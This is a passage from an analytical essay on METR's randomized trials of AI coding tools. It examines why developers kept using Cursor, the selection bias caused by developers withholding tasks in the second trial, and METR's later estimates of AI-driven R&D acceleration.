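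A developer who stopped using Cursor did not necessarily stop using AI. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025, and anyone who moved to it would count as having left Cursor. METR's outline for the exit interviews included questions about whether developers planned to use AI tools in future, and whether they planned to use them more than they had planned to before the trial. Those answers would have been more useful than the retention figure, but METR did not tabulate them.

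### Reasons to keep a slower tool

Becker told Reuters in July 2025 that developers kept using Cursor because working with AI takes less effort and is more pleasant. During the trial, METR paid them by the hour, so someone who took 119 minutes over a 100-minute task earned $47.50 more. After the trial, the extra 19 minutes came out of their own time. If they were aware of the extra time, their continued use is somewhat better evidence than their use during the trial that they prefer an easier way of working.

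Developers gave mixed answers about effort in the interviews. METR's paper does not compare the effort ratings for AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks, which would have tested Becker's explanation more directly. The ratings still would not have settled whether the work was more pleasant, because a task can be more engaging without being easy. Domenic Denicola, the jsdom maintainer, found some repetitive tasks "more engaging" with AI.

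Developers may also have kept Cursor for work that the trial hardly covered. All the tasks came from projects they knew well, but even in those projects they described AI as more useful on the unfamiliar parts. One got help writing a kind of test he had never written before. Another asked Cursor how his project tested a certain kind of warning, and it found a helper function he did not know existed. A developer who used Cursor mainly for unfamiliar work after the trial could save time with it, even if it had slowed him down on his usual bug fixes.

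It is also unclear which part of Cursor they kept using. During the trial, developers used the agent on 55% of AI-allowed tasks and the chat on 48%, but they used autocomplete on the vast majority. Autocomplete needs no prompt and little waiting, so someone could give up the agent, keep autocomplete and still count as a continuing user. Someone who used no AI at all could count as one too. Developers found Cursor and Visual Studio Code equivalent with the AI features turned off, so they had little reason to go back to their old editor, even though doing so would have been easy.

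The price gave developers little reason to stop either. Cursor's cheapest paid subscription cost $20 in mid-2026, according to *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026). A developer would earn that in eight minutes at the trial's hourly rate, so even someone who paid for Cursor personally would not need to get much out of it to justify the price.

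Some developers may have kept using Cursor to prepare for later tools. Denicola accepted METR's result and still expected AI to become useful on large projects like his. He thought running many agents in parallel was the most promising approach, and said that if he were doing the trial's tasks again for maximum productivity, he would write detailed descriptions of all nine AI-allowed tasks and hand them to agents at the same time. He also thought it would be worth spending time finding the best rules and tools if he could use such agents in his day job. A developer with that view could reasonably put up with a slow tool for a while to learn.

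Developers might also have kept using AI because it had made them worse at working without it, a possibility Rush raised in the reply that Willison quotes. But the trial lasted only a month or two for most developers, so lost skill is unlikely to explain why many of the 69% kept using Cursor.

### Whether a mistaken belief would be enough

METR's argument for real value depends on how many developers would have kept using Cursor if its only effect were a false impression of speed. Most of them might well have kept it, because a programmer who thinks a tool saves a fifth of their time has an obvious reason to keep using it, even if the belief is false. Most developers would probably keep Cursor whether or not it had real value, so high retention is weak evidence of that value.

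METR uses this reasoning when it names over-optimism as a likely cause of the slowdown. If over-optimism could keep developers using AI through weeks of slower work, it could keep them using Cursor afterwards. The short-task experiments described earlier also suggest this, since people who had just used AI were more likely to choose it again, although it had saved them little or no time.

METR claims only that miscalibration is unlikely to be the sole reason developers kept using Cursor. That may well be true, since some developers reported less effort and some got help with unfamiliar code. The retention figure adds little to this evidence. A better test would be to show developers their own results and then see who kept using Cursor.

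Asking people what they would give up for AI has the same problem. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence. It had to estimate salaries with an AI model, and some respondents gave amounts above their whole estimated wage. Employees also do not receive most of the value of their work. And someone who wrongly believes that AI doubles their output will offer a large share of their salary to keep it. METR suggests that researchers running a future survey should actually take away some respondents' access for a month, which would at least make the question less hypothetical.

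### Developers who would not work without AI

One participant told METR that they were unlikely to join another trial because they did not want to give up AI on half of their work. They would be turning down $150 an hour for tasks of their own choosing, a real sacrifice, so the remark is stronger evidence of attachment to AI than leaving an editor installed. However, it came from only one person and concerned a study that did not yet exist.

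In the second trial, the attitude was common enough to spoil the data. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR collected data from 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR again chose at random whether developers could use AI on each task, but this time it paid them $50 an hour.

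Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spread among open-source developers during 2025, and more developers now refused to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR does not give the share of tasks withheld.

The developers commented on both speed and comfort. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A developer from the first trial felt torn when METR asked them to return, because they wanted to help but "really like using AI!"

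### The second trial's estimates

When AI was allowed, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR describes the first result as "a speedup of -18%", which could be misread as a slowdown.

Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result would establish a speedup even if the data were sound. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

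The change since the first trial is somewhat clearer. Allowing AI multiplied task times by 1.19 in the first trial and by 0.82 for the returning developers in the second, so the multiplier fell by about 31%. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 5% to 50% for that fall. But the first estimate covers all 16 developers and the second covers only the ten who returned, who may have differed from the other six from the start.

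The difference between returning and new developers is even harder to interpret. Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI produces real gains on new code, but that these gains shrink or reverse on mature projects. If so, the new recruits might be expected to gain more, since some worked on newer projects, yet their estimated speedup was smaller. The intervals overlap so much that this smaller estimate is hardly evidence against the conjecture, and METR did not design the trial to test it.

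METR thinks the estimates are probably too low, because the missing tasks and developers are the ones people expected AI to help most. Suppose, for example, that AI makes no difference to nine of a developer's tasks but cuts the tenth from 20 hours to two. On the logarithmic scale METR used in the first trial, the average saving across all ten is about 21%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the measured saving is zero. METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem affected, which limits the bias, but the missing developers may include the heaviest users of AI.

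The first trial showed that developers are poor judges of how much AI helps them, so one cannot simply add the savings they expect to the estimate. METR's argument needs only the weaker assumption that the tasks developers held back would, on average, have gained more from AI than the ones they submitted. The first trial gives that some support, because AI did best on the tasks where developers had forecast the largest savings.

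The lower pay made the selection worse. Someone willing to work without AI for $150 an hour might refuse for $50. The refusals therefore don't measure how much more attached developers became to AI between the two trials. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut also contributed.

Unfinished tasks probably also lowered the estimates. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they could not use AI, and one completed none of their AI-disallowed tasks. If developers gave up mainly on hard tasks, the remaining AI-disallowed tasks were easier, which made working without AI look faster than it was.

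Developers also had trouble timing tasks while agents ran, which creates a different problem. If someone spends 20 minutes of an hour on other work but records the full hour, the AI-allowed time is 20 minutes too long. If they guess how long they actively worked on the task, the recorded time could be too long or too short. Task times can also hide a real gain, because a developer who supervises three agents for an hour may finish three tasks, but each will still seem to have taken an hour. Denicola had pointed out that the first trial could not measure this way of working, because its developers did one task at a time.

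Some participants also said they now attempted different kinds of tasks, chosen to suit AI. METR (2026) explains in a separate note why the speedup on such tasks can differ from the speedup on people's old tasks and from the gain in the value of their work. So even an accurate estimate of time saved would not measure how much more useful work the developers were doing.

The second trial is better evidence of why people keep using AI than the 69% figure. Developers gave up paid work, or withheld tasks they could have been paid for, rather than do without AI. Their expectations may have been too high, but by then the measured effect had also moved toward a speedup, so a false impression of speed is a less convincing explanation than it was for the first trial. The same conclusion can't be drawn about the first trial, because its developers were choosing whether to keep much weaker tools.

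### METR's later estimates

METR's estimates from later in 2026 are higher, but they measure other things. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

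In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how fast the company's models are improving. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the main estimate is that they are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate concerns a whole company's progress, which depends on much more than how long a programmer takes to fix a bug.

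METR has also tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours to make the same program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back tasks where AI would help most. But everyone also had AI, so the pilot measures the gain from a better model, not how fast participants would have been without AI.
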